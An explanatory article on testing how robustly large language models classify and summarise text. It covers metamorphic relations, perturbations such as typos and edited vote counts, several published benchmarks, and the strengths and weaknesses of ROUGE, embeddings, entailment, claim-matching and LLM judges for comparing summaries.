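# Testing the robustness of text summarisation by large language models

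## What is a robustness test, and what is a metamorphic relation?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its common uses include classification and summarisation. A classifier returns one label from a short list, such as the topic of a news story or the mood of a film review. A summariser writes a new, shorter text that keeps the main points of a document.

A robustness test makes a small, deliberate change to a model's input and checks whether the model still behaves as it should. Researchers call the change a perturbation. It might be a typo, a paraphrase or a different number. Take this short news item:

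> On Tuesday the city council voted 7 to 2 to close the Elm Street library. Councillor Maria Ortiz opposed the closure. Repairs would cost $3 million. The library opened in 1962.

A classifier that sorts stories by topic should return "local politics". A summariser might write "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Elm Street library, which needs $3 million of repairs", but many other sentences would be just as good. If misspelling "library" as "libary" changes the classifier's label to "education", the classifier has made an error, because no reader would change their mind about the topic over a missing letter.

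### Robustness and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a model gets right, while robustness concerns what happens to the output when the input changes. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays stable or correct when someone perturbs the input, or when the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An output can be stable without being correct. A classifier that returns "sport" for every text is perfectly stable and nearly useless. Another classifier might label 95 out of 100 clean stories correctly but mislabel ten of those 95 when a few typos are added, and its accuracy on clean text would not reveal this.

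Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, pull stability and correctness apart in a formula. Slightly simplified, it is a sum:

L(f(X), Y) + α · L(f(X′), Y′) + β · d(f(X), f(X′))

Here f is the model, X and Y are the original inputs and their correct answers, and X′ and Y′ are the edited inputs and their correct answers. L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The distance d measures how much the two sets of outputs differ, and the weights α and β set how much each part of the sum counts. A robust model keeps the sum low even under the most damaging perturbation in a given set.

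A tester needs right answers to compute either loss term, and somebody has to supply them. The tester can compute the distance term without them, because it measures only how much the output changed. The formula also allows Y′ to differ from Y. A typo normally leaves the right answer unchanged, but other edits change it, and a model that then repeats its old output has failed.

Papers on robustness do not all measure the same thing. Kumar and Mishra put the lack of a standard definition first among the field's difficulties because it makes studies hard to compare, and their own working definition includes safety and fairness. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines robustness more narrowly, as the ability to give accurate and relevant responses to text that contains natural-language perturbations. This definition is much closer to what a test with a misspelled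 word can measure.

### Accidents, attacks and the place of the edit

Some perturbations imitate accidental errors. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* adopts a distinction from machine translation research, between natural noise (spelling errors found in real text) and synthetic noise (such as swapped letters, random shuffling and simulated typing errors). Kumar and Mishra add errors made by software that converts speech or scanned pages into text.

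An attack may use exactly the same misspelling as a random test, but the attacker chooses it differently. A tester who drops letters at random gets a sample of ordinary slips, while an attacker tries one edit after another until the label flips and keeps the edit that worked. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines a model's resistance to the worst attack in a given family separately from how little its output distribution shifts under small perturbations. A classifier could handle 999 out of 1,000 random typos correctly and still fail every time on one particular misspelling, so a good score on random typos is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

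A language model receives its task and its material as one piece of text, for instance "Give the topic of this story" followed by the story, and a tester can edit either part. Zhang and colleagues consider this one of the main differences from older machine learning, where the noise was in the data. With a language model, the task's wording, examples and length can all cause problems.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the input as a pair ⟨i, p⟩, where i is the text and p is the instruction. They edit only i, because outputs can't be compared unless the instruction stays the same. If a tester misspelled "library" and also replaced "Give the topic" with "What is this about?", a new label could come from either edit. A test of how a model handles documents should therefore change only the document.

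### The oracle problem

A tester needs some way of telling whether an output is wrong, which software engineers call a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's 1978 work and define an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes between a system's correct and incorrect behaviour. A formal specification or an earlier version of the program can serve as an oracle. When nothing better is available, a person judges the output. For a topic classifier, the oracle is usually a set of human-assigned labels.

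The oracle problem is that an affordable oracle often doesn't exist. Labelling 100,000 news stories by hand is expensive, and judging 100,000 summaries would cost far more, because the judge has to read each document as well as its summary. A stored reference answer is of limited help, because a document can have many acceptable summaries that differ in style, structure and level of detail (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*).

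Metamorphic testing avoids part of this difficulty by comparing outputs with each other. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes sines. Few people could tell by looking whether −0.5365 is the correct sine of 12. However, sin(x) equals sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without knowing either sine.

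The method goes back to a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), *Metamorphic Testing*. Testers usually set a test aside once the program passes it. *Metamorphic Testing* proposes using each passed test to create new ones, on the assumption that the program still contains errors. In one example, a program looks up a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Asked for 25, it correctly returns position 6, but a bug makes it skip an element whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. Searching for the two neighbours of 25 exposes the bug, because the program reports that neither 18 nor 40 is in the list.

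### The definition

A metamorphic relation is a rule about several inputs and their outputs: if the inputs are related in a stated way, the outputs must be related in a stated way. Cho and colleagues write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Rᵢ is the input relation, Rₒ the output relation, and f the program under test. For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₁) = f(x₂). For the topic classifier, Rᵢ could be "x₂ is x₁ with a typo that doesn't change the meaning", and Rₒ could be "both texts get the same label". The original text x₁ is the source input, and the edited text x₂ that the tester makes from it is the follow-up input.

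The output relation does not have to be equality. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. Their Google search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and their search for "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the relation held.

The arrow in the formula means that the rule applies only to inputs that satisfy Rᵢ. If a typo generator drops the first letter of "close" in the news item, the council votes to "lose" the library. "Lose" is a correctly spelled word with a different meaning, so the pair of texts no longer falls under a rule about harmless typos, and the test has no valid result whatever the model outputs.

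How strongly a broken relation indicates a fault depends on how good the relation is. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition, so any violation indicates a fault. Relations for the sine function can be proved, but relations for language rest on someone's judgement, which can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues give the example of replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" and requiring the sentiment label to stay the same. That is reasonable when the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but it would be a bad rule for a system that awards stars. Cho and colleagues similarly note that a sentiment score may properly rise when "superb" replaces "great". They describe metamorphic relations for language as closer to guidelines than to exact properties, which seems right.

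The method has spread nonetheless. Zheng and colleagues searched the literature up to 30 April 2026 and reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. Seventy of them use the method to test language models or systems built on them. Thirty-four use language models to help with the testing, for example by proposing relations or writing the edited inputs, so eleven must do both. Publication picked up after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and grew fastest after 2024. The count probably misses some relevant work, because the database search required a term such as "metamorphic testing" or "metamorphic relation" in the title, abstract or keywords, and language researchers have long run tests of the same design under other names, such as "invariance tests". Following up citations brought in 17 of the 93 studies, but it would recover only some of the work the search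 missed.

### One test, step by step

Zheng and colleagues divide a metamorphic test into four phases. Applied to the topic label of the library story, they look like this:

1. Choose a source text. Any text will do if the relation makes sense for it. Here it is the four-sentence news item as printed above.
2. Transform it. The tester changes "library" to "libary" in the first sentence and touches nothing else. The meaning survives, so the input relation holds.
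3. Run the model on both texts. The instruction is the same each time: choose one topic from "local politics", "business", "education" and "sport".
4. Check the relation. The two labels should be identical.

If the model returns "local politics" both times, the relation holds and the test passes. If it returns "local politics" for the source and "education" for the follow-up, the relation fails. Because both texts have the same topic, the tester then knows that at least one of the labels is wrong, but can't tell which from the comparison alone.

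Nobody had to specify that "local politics" was the right answer. The same four steps would work on a million unlabelled news stories, which is why software frameworks such as METAL and LLMORPH automate them.

Passing the test, however, proves rather little. Suppose the $3 million had led the model to return "business" for both texts. The relation would hold even though both labels were wrong. The classifier that returns "sport" for everything would also pass, on every text. Chen, Cheung and Yiu noted a similar asymmetry in program checkers, an older technique in which a second program verifies the output of the first. An output that the checker rejects is definitely incorrect, but one that it accepts may still be incorrect. Zheng and colleagues describe the same weakness in tests that look for invented facts by rephrasing a question, because a model that repeats the same falsehood under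 every phrasing passes.

Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three models, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using datasets that already had human labels, so they could check each test result against the known answer to the source input. In about 27 per cent of the tests, the relation held although the source answer was wrong. In about another 10 per cent, the source answer was wrong and the relation failed. The tests therefore missed a wrong source answer roughly three times in four. Cho and colleagues suggest this is because a model that gets the original wrong will often get the edited version wrong in a similar way.

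That figure needs careful interpretation, partly because summarisation was not among the four tasks tested. They were question answering, sentiment analysis, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. The share of tests that passed on a wrong answer ranged from 13 per cent for sentiment analysis to 57 per cent for naming relations. For that last task, the dataset offers several possible relations for each text, and Cho and colleagues picked one at random as the right answer. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so if the chosen answer is "son", a model that answers "successor" is marked wrong. Some of the tests that passed on a "wrong" answer therefore passed on a correct one. This problem largely doesn't affect sentiment analysis and the sentence-pair task, because their outputs are easy to compare,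 but the metamorphic relation still held on a wrong source answer in 13 and 23 per cent of their tests, respectively.

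## Why can a classifier's tests not simply be reused for summaries?

The test of the topic classifier ended with one line of code that checked whether the two labels were identical. Most of that test can be reused for a summariser, including the news item, the typo and the fixed instruction. But checking whether the two outputs are identical no longer works, and for many edits it is not obvious what result to expect.

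### Many correct wordings

Suppose a summariser reads the original story and writes "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Elm Street library, which needs $3 million of repairs." It then reads the copy with the typo and writes "City councillors decided by 7 votes to 2 to shut the library on Elm Street, where repairs would cost $3 million." Both summaries are fine, but a test that requires identical output would report a failure.

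The two sentences use different wording for four things: the council, its decision, the building and the repairs. With three names for the council ("the council", "the city council", "city councillors") and two wordings for each of the other parts, there are already 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 sentences with the same content. A summariser that picked one of the 24 at random each time would fail the identity test in 23 cases out of 24, about 96 per cent, without ever writing a bad summary. Real models don't pick at random, but many vary their wording between runs even when the document is unchanged.

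*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) describes a task partly by its set of admissible outputs. For sentiment classification, that set is {positive, negative}. For translation, it is every sentence of the target language, and summarisation is clearly like translation in this respect. The obvious change is to test whether two summaries say the same thing, rather than whether they are identical. This requires a comparator, a procedure for deciding whether two texts agree in content. Michel points out that it is not clear how to efficiently measure the similarity in meaning of even two sentences.

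### How much of the document the output keeps

A topic label omits nearly everything in a text. The label "local politics" does not include who voted, on what, or by what margin. A tester can therefore change the vote from 7–2 to 5–4, or alter almost any other detail of the library story, and still expect the same label.

A summary keeps some of the detail, so after the same edit, a summary that still gives the vote as 7 to 2 is wrong. Worse, a summariser that returned the same sentence for both versions would pass the classifier's test because it failed to update the vote. In the typo example the identity test raised a false alarm, which a person can at least look into, but here the error goes unnoticed.

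Researchers often call a harmless edit "meaning-preserving", as if this were a property of the edit alone. It depends on the task too. Write C(x) for the set of all correct outputs for a text x on some task. An edit that turns x into x′ preserves meaning for that task if

C(x) = C(x′)

For the topic classifier, both sets contain only "local politics" after the vote changes, so the edit preserves meaning. For the summariser, the two sets differ. Summaries that mention a 7 to 2 vote belong only to the first set, and those that mention a 5 to 4 vote belong only to the second. Summaries that give no count, such as "The council will close the Elm Street library", belong to both. The summariser therefore has to change its output only if its first summary gave the vote count.

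### What the summary leaves out

A summary also has to select what to include. Suppose a tester deletes the sentence "Repairs would cost $3 million." The document's topic stays the same, but whether the summary should change depends on its length. The seven-word headline "Council votes to close Elm Street library" doesn't mention the repairs, so it need not change. The 18-word summary above has to lose its last clause. If it still mentions $3 million, it is no longer faithful, meaning that it contains a claim its source document does not support.

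What belongs in a summary also depends on its purpose. Most readers would not miss "The library opened in 1962", but the editor of a local history newsletter might put that date first. Salience is the usual word for how much a piece of information deserves a place in a summary of a given length and purpose. Two competent editors can disagree about it, so a tester who deletes a moderately important sentence may be unable to defend any prediction about the result.

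Adding sentences to the source text causes a further complication. "The meeting lasted two hours" should make no difference to a short summary, while "The mayor has promised to veto the decision" belongs in almost any summary of the story. With a 20-word limit, the summary may leave out the repair bill to make room for the veto, even though nobody edited that fact in the source. A tester who only checked whether the old facts had survived would report a fault in a sensible summary.

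The table below lists six edits to the library story, applied one at a time. The classifier chooses from the same four topics as before, and the summary starts as the 18-word sentence about the vote and the repairs.

| Edit | Right topic label | Right summary |
|---|---|---|
| "library" becomes "libary" | Unchanged | Same content, in any wording |
| "Repairs would cost $3 million" becomes "The repair bill would come to $3 million" | Unchanged | Same content, in any wording |
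| "7 to 2" becomes "5 to 4" | Unchanged | Gives the new count, or no count |
| Delete "The library opened in 1962" | Unchanged | Same content, because the date was not in it |
| Add "The mayor has promised to veto the decision" | Unchanged | Mentions the veto, and may drop the repairs to make room |
| "city council" becomes "school board", and "Councillor" becomes "Board member" | Probably "education", though "local politics" is defensible | Names the school board, and otherwise keeps its content |

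Five of the six edits do not change the label, so a single rule ("same label") covers those five. For the summary, three of the edits should leave the content the same and three should change it. A tester therefore needs two kinds of metamorphic relation. An invariance relation requires the content of the output to stay the same. A predicted-change relation requires it to change in a way the tester states before running the test.

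### Test suites for generated text

Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets* that methods which assume a known change to the label or reference answer do not work for generation. Earlier work on edited test sets had mostly studied classification, where the tester knows what each edit should do to the label. Their example is CheckList, a testing framework from 2020, in which a negation should flip a sentiment classifier's label and swapping one name for another should leave it unchanged. Generated text can be correct in many different wordings, and the number of possible outputs is exponentially large. When an edit changes the output, they argue, it is unclear whether the change was wanted or whether it improved the text.

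To solve this, Mille and colleagues built the test sets together with a detailed description of what the models produced. They made 80 "challenge sets", each aimed at a particular kind of input, and grouped them into 12 suites for GEM, a benchmark for text generation. Some sets contained existing examples with a common feature, some new material such as articles about Covid-19, and some edited inputs. They edited inputs from only one summarisation dataset, XSum, in which models write one-sentence summaries of English news articles. They translated articles into German and back, added typos at two rates, and removed final punctuation marks.

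The final check differs from the classifier's. Mille and colleagues scored each output against a reference text rather than comparing the two outputs with each other. They then compared the scores for about 500 edited inputs with the scores for the same inputs before editing. They reasoned that a good model should get the same scores both times. Under this rule, the output can change by any amount as long as its quality is maintained.

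Mille and colleagues tested four sizes of mT5, a multilingual language model, with between 300 million and 3.7 billion parameters. Scores dropped significantly after the edits on every performance measure except BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, whose results tended to differ from the others. They suggest that this may be because BLEURT is the only one of their measures trained to detect edits like theirs. These models are now small and old, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to how current summarisers would perform. The difference between measures is more worrying, because it means a model's apparent robustness can depend on how the tester scores it.

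The approach has two other weaknesses for summaries. It needs a reference summary for every document, which metamorphic testing is meant to avoid. It also relies on the reference remaining correct after the edit. Mille and colleagues checked this only loosely, rejecting a back-translation if its length differed from the original's by more than 35 per cent, and 99.8 per cent of the XSum back-translations passed. A translation that turned "voted to close" into "voted not to close" would also pass, and the model would then lose points for summarising its input correctly.

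Mille and colleagues also replaced numbers with random ones in WebNLG, a dataset where models write sentences from lists of facts. They state that none of their edits changes the expected output, but a sentence about a building with 54 floors has to change if the input now gives 71. Presumably they updated the reference text, since their framework allows this. Their claim would then be true of the expected score but not of the expected text.

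### A formula for fair attacks

Two years earlier, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) had examined how adversarial edits affect meaning in machine translation, in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. Attacks on sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another, try to find small edits to the input that ruin the output. Michel and colleagues objected that most researchers had measured only the damage to the output. If an attacker replaces a word with its opposite, the translation should change, so a very different translation is not the model's fault. They proposed that an adversarial edit should preserve meaning in the source and destroy it in the output.

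Their formula combines the two requirements. Let x be the original sentence, x′ the edited one, y a reference translation, and f(x) and f(x′) the model's two translations. A function s gives the similarity of two texts as a number from 0 to 1. The damage to the output is the relative drop in similarity to the reference:

d = [s(y, f(x)) − s(y, f(x′))] / s(y, f(x))

If the second translation is at least as close to the reference as the first, d is 0. The success of the attack is

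S = s(x, x′) + d

and the attack counts as successful if S is greater than 1. This is the same as requiring d > 1 − s(x, x′), so the edit must have damaged the output more than it damaged the source.

In one example from Michel and colleagues, the attacker misspelled three words of a nine-word French sentence about companies putting money back into lawsuits. The edited sentence had a similarity of 0.81 to the original. The translation became "de plus.", which isn't English, and the relative drop, d, was 0.84. The sum, S, was therefore 1.65, a clear success. In another example, the attacker misspelled two words of "C'était en Juillet 1969", leaving a similarity of 0.54. The translation went from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." It had lost the month, but d was 0, so S was only 0.54. Michel and colleagues measured similarity by counting shared character sequences, and the broken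 translation begins with "This is", as does the reference, "This is from July, 1969." By that measure, the broken translation was no further from the reference than the good one.

The formula changed which attacks looked best. For one of the French-to-English models, an attack that could substitute any word reduced the output score by 25.6 per cent on average, against 23.6 per cent for an attack that only scrambled or repeated letters within a word. But the any-word attack produced edits such as "construisant faire cela ?" (roughly "building do this?") in place of "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), and its average source similarity was only 0.74, compared with 0.87 for the letter attack. Adding the score reduction to the source similarity gives about 1.00 for the any-word attack and 1.10 for the letter attack. Of the three attacks that Michel and colleagues tried, only the letter attack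 had an average consistently above 1.

They say that the formula extends to classification if the tester scores each label as right or wrong and adapts the threshold. The threshold has to change because d can only be 0 or 1 for a single label, so any edit that turns a right label into a wrong one makes S at least 1, even if the attacker has replaced the entire text.

Summaries cause a different problem, as the vote in the library story shows. A crude measure of similarity is the share of words that stay the same. The story has 31 words and the edit changes two, so the source similarity is 29/31, or 0.94. Suppose the reference is the 18-word summary, and the model reproduces it exactly for the original story and correctly writes "5 to 4" for the edited one. Similarity to the reference then falls from 1 to 16/18, so d is 0.11 and S is 1.05. The formula therefore counts a correct update as a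 successful attack. This happens because a summary is shorter than its document, so the same two words make up a larger share of it. With a 1,000-word article, the source similarity would be almost 1, and nearly any correct update would look like a fault.

Michel and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on a particular similarity measure, and a better measure does help. Their human raters used a scale from 0 to 5, on which 2 means "Some key information is different". Suppose a rater gives both the edited story and the updated summary a 2. If we divide the ratings by five to get similarities, the source similarity is 0.4 and d is 0.6. S is then exactly 1, so the attack doesn't count as a success. The formula can therefore work for summaries, but only with a reference summary to compare against and a measure that scores a changed number as a real change in meaning.

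### The same edits on six tasks

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether an edit's effect depends on the task by applying the same kinds of edit to four classification tasks and two generation tasks. The classification tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting contradictions in dialogues, coreference resolution (deciding which person a pronoun refers to) and named entity recognition (finding the names in a text and labelling each as a person, a place and so on). The generation tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and IFEval, a set of writing instructions that a program can check, such as "use 2 bullet points".

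There were 17 kinds of edit, from spelling errors to a rewrite in Singaporean English. GPT-4o wrote most of the edits, and a program discarded any that changed more characters than expected. For the classification tasks, paid annotators first checked that each edit was correct and fluent. Annotators then labelled the edited text without seeing the original label. For the generation tasks, Otmakhova and colleagues did a similar check themselves and used only 13 kinds of edit. Each kind produced about 100 edited texts per task.

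Relabelling allows the right answer to change. In one mathematics problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity team. How many students are not on the team? The answer is 24 − 4 − 3 = 17. If the problem is edited to say that a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on the team, the answer becomes 7, and a model that still answers 17 has failed.

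Otmakhova and colleagues call their measure "unrobustness":

U = (100 / N) · Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

For each of the N pairs, oᵢ is 1 if the model answered the original correctly and 0 if it did not. The value mᵢ is the same score for the edited version, judged against the updated answer, so a model is not penalised for changing its answer when the right answer changes. It is penalised if an edit turns its wrong answer into a right one, on the grounds that its answer depended on how the text was written. For named entity recognition, both values can also lie between 0 and 1, because a model can find some of the names and miss others.

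The annotators' labels show that whether an edit is "meaning-preserving" depends on the task, even among classifiers. Swapping the roles of two people or things, as in "Bob sued Bill" and "Bill sued Bob", changed the right answer for 33 per cent of the dialogues and 82 per cent of the coreference sentences. Replacing names with names from other parts of the world changed the right answer for every text in named entity recognition, since the names are the answer.

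The table gives average unrobustness for the five models tested on all six tasks: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The averages are calculated from the results Otmakhova and colleagues report for each model.

| Edit | Film reviews | Dialogues | Coreference | Named entities | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a negation | 17 | 28 | 24 | 8 | 13 | 23 |
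| Active to passive voice | 5 | 5 | 20 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Names and items from other regions | 7 | 14 | 7 | 25 | 4 | 11 |
| Change capital letters | 3 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| Misspell a word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Average of all edits used | 5 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 10 |

Changing the voice of a sentence was among the most damaging edits for coreference but made little difference to the mathematics problems. New names were by far the most damaging edit for named entity recognition, where negation mattered much less than elsewhere. Small differences in the table mean little, because each cell covers only about 100 texts and the margins are wide. For example, GPT-5's score for negation in coreference was 22.4, with an interval from 15.3 to 31.7. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also ran at a setting that makes their output partly random, so some of their apparent reactions to the edits may be ordinary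 variation. But a gap like the one between 25 and 4 for new names is too large for such variation to explain.

A tester can therefore learn little from a high robustness score on topic labels about how the same model will handle summaries. FLUKE does not fill that gap. It included no summarisation task, and a program marked the output of both generation tasks as right or wrong, as the formula for U requires. In GSM8K, only the final number counted, and such a number is close to a label with very many possible values. The testing framework METAL keeps separate templates for classification and generation tasks for much the same reason.

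### Is the difference only one of degree?

The two generation tasks in FLUKE have almost the lowest and highest averages in the table, and the four classification tasks fall between them or level with them. This is a reason to doubt that there is a sharp line between labels and generated text. Classification and summarisation may be two ends of a scale.

Labels are often less tidy than those in the topic classifier example. The school board version of the library story has two defensible topics, and Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. In FLUKE, annotators agreed much less about names from other regions (0.59 on the measure of majority agreement) than about negated film reviews (0.84). Some classifiers, such as those for named entity recognition, also keep more detail from the text than a topic classifier does.

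Generated text can be very uniform. Mille and colleagues counted the different words their models used on each test set. The 600-million-parameter mT5 used 4,682 on XSum but only 133 on E2E, where the task is to describe a restaurant from a list of its attributes. A larger test set gives a model more chances to use new words, but a measure of word variety over stretches of text of fixed length showed a similar contrast (0.72 for XSum and 0.28 for E2E).

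E2E is not a summarisation task, but summaries can be just as formulaic. Suppose the council's clerk wants every decision in the form "The council voted [number] to [number] to [action]." A tester can treat each of the three slots as a label. After the typo, all three should stay the same. When the vote changes, the first two should read 5 and 4. Whoever wrote the template has already decided what to include and how to phrase everything except the action.

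The objection is largely right and useful to a tester, because the more the instruction restricts the output, the closer the check can be to the simple one used for a classifier. But the tester is then testing a different task. A model could fill in three slots perfectly and still, when writing freely, give the history of the building more prominence than the vote or invent a reason for the closure. The effect of an edit varied so much between tasks in FLUKE that good results with the template would be weak evidence about ordinary summaries.

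Ambiguity is also a much larger problem for summaries than for classification. Otmakhova and colleagues rejected edited texts that annotators labelled "neutral" or "not sure", and still had about 100 texts for each kind of edit. This would not work for free-form summaries, because rejecting every document with more than one good summary would leave nothing to test.

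## How can a test tell that two differently worded summaries say the same thing?

A tester of free-form summaries needs a comparator that can separate a change of wording from a change of content. People do this well but slowly, so testers usually leave the job to a program. Five methods are common, and three versions of the library summary show where each tends to go wrong:

- Original: "The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Elm Street library, which needs $3 million of repairs."
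- Reworded: "City councillors decided by 7 votes to 2 to shut the library on Elm Street, where repairs would cost $3 million."
- Reversed: "The council voted 2 to 7 to close the Elm Street library, which needs $3 million of repairs."

The reworded summary gives the same facts as the original, but in the reversed one the closure was voted down. A good comparator should therefore match the original only with the reworded summary.

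### Shared words

ROUGE is a family of measures that count the words or word sequences two texts have in common. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and its F-score is

F = 2 × shared words / (words in text 1 + words in text 2)

The original has 18 words and the reworded summary has 21. They share 11 ("7", "2", "the", "Elm", "Street", "library", "$3", "million", "repairs" and "to" twice), so F is 22/39, or 0.56. The reversed summary contains the same 18 words as the original, so it scores a perfect 1.00. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, takes some account of order but still gives 0.22 for the reworded summary and 0.88 for the reversed one. With either score, if the threshold is low enough for the reworded summary to pass, the reversed summary also passes, even though it gets the vote wrong.

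Low scores for good summaries are normal. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) scored one human summary of each of 100 news articles against ten other human summaries of the same article. The average ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, was only 0.286.

He and colleagues then damaged the human summaries in various ways and checked whether each measure's score fell. When they cut words off the end, several scores did not fall steadily, including ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and some versions of BERTScore, which matches words by meaning rather than spelling. BERTScore's F-score combines precision (how much of the summary has a match in the reference) with recall (how much of the reference has a match in the summary). Cutting the end lowered recall but raised precision,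 and the two effects cancelled out. They think precision rose because different summaries of an article overlap most near the beginning. They advise testers to report precision and recall separately, or to give recall more weight.

### Sentence embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

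cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

A test can use an embedding model to turn each summary into a list of numbers, then compute the cosine similarity between the two lists. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The tester accepts a pair if the cosine is above some threshold, such as 0.85.

The oldest version gives each word a fixed list of numbers and averages these lists over the whole summary. Because the original and the reversed summary contain the same words, their averages are identical and the cosine is exactly 1. Newer models take word order into account, but the cosine can still be very close to 1. In an invented example, the reworded summary might score 0.90 and the reversed one 0.97.

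Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took 1,000 correct short answers and rewrote each so that only the key fact changed. The average cosine between the right and wrong answers was 0.91. Real paraphrases don't always score much higher, so a high cosine doesn't show that two texts say the same thing. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares versions of a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. Two affirmative versions that differed by two words had a cosine of 0.96, while inserting "not", so that funding might not be available, gave 0.98.

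Embedding models are particularly weak at numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 models 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number (Alice owns 20 per cent, or Alice owns 5 per cent). The right answer's embedding should be closer to the question's. Averaged over all models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, it was closer 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. This task is harder than comparing summaries, since it requires knowing that 20 is more than 15 and not merely that 20 and 5 differ. But *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) also found that, for 19 of 24 models, the similarity of two numbers followed their spelling more closely than their value (by spelling, 200 is closer to 900 than to 199).

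Training can reduce the problem. To detect unreliable answers from the disagreement among several attempts, Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder on sets of three answers to the same question, two right and one wrong, until the two right answers were closer together than either was to the wrong one. With this encoder, their best method scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The encoder takes the question as input along with the answer, so it can learn which fact matters, whereas a summary has several facts that matter and no question to single one out.

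### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must also accept the second. Entailment models take two texts and give probabilities for three verdicts: entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither). To check whether two texts mean the same, a tester runs the model in both directions. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) states the rule formally. Texts a and b are equivalent if and only if

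P(a entails b) > τ and P(b entails a) > τ

where τ is a threshold. A perfect entailment model would get both library pairs right. The original and the reworded summary entail each other, while a 7 to 2 vote contradicts a 2 to 7 vote.

The method tends to fail when one text has more detail than the other. Hoche and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as a three-word reply naming Paris and a full sentence about the French capital, and found an average score of 0.29. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct accounts of mammals that failed the check because one added "like humans and dogs". It proposes cosine similarity instead, which avoids that failure but again has trouble with changed facts.

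*BALAR* (2026) uses a looser rule, which counts two answers as equivalent if neither contradicts the other and at least one entails the other, because a correct answer may omit minor details. For example, the original summary entails the headline "Council votes to close Elm Street library", but the headline does not entail the summary, since it gives no vote count or repair bill. The strict rule rejects this pair and the looser rule accepts it. In a robustness test, the strict rule will flag a second summary that merely adds "on Tuesday", but the looser one will miss a summariser that drops half its facts because of a typo. I expect most testers to want something in between, which requires checking individual facts.

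### Single claims

A tester can split each summary into short claims and match them. The original gives four:

1. The council voted to close the library.
2. The vote was 7 to 2.
3. The library is on Elm Street.
4. The library needs $3 million of repairs.

The reworded summary matches on all four facts, so it scores 1. The reversed summary matches on three, so it scores 0.75. Unlike cosine similarity, this comparison also shows which fact changed.

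Splitting a summary into claims can introduce errors. A program might extract "The council voted to close the library" from the reversed summary, although a 2 to 7 vote would have kept it open. The claim sounds right only because the program has separated it from the count. The score also depends on how finely the program splits the summary. If the repairs and their cost are separate claims, the reversed summary scores 4 out of 5, or 0.80, despite the same error. It is safer to fail any pair with a contradicted claim, however many other claims match, and to treat missing claims separately.

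Somebody also has to decide which claims match. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o did similar matching between descriptions of errors in a summary and a list of known errors. Human annotators matched a development set of 140 samples to check GPT-4o's work. A tester who matches claims by program should also check a sample of the matches against human ones.

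### A language model as judge

The most flexible way to compare two summaries is to give them to a language model with an instruction such as "List every factual difference between these two summaries, ignoring wording, and then answer 'same' or 'different'." A capable model will probably classify both library pairs correctly. This method's typical errors are harder to predict than ROUGE's because they depend on the model, the instruction and the subject.

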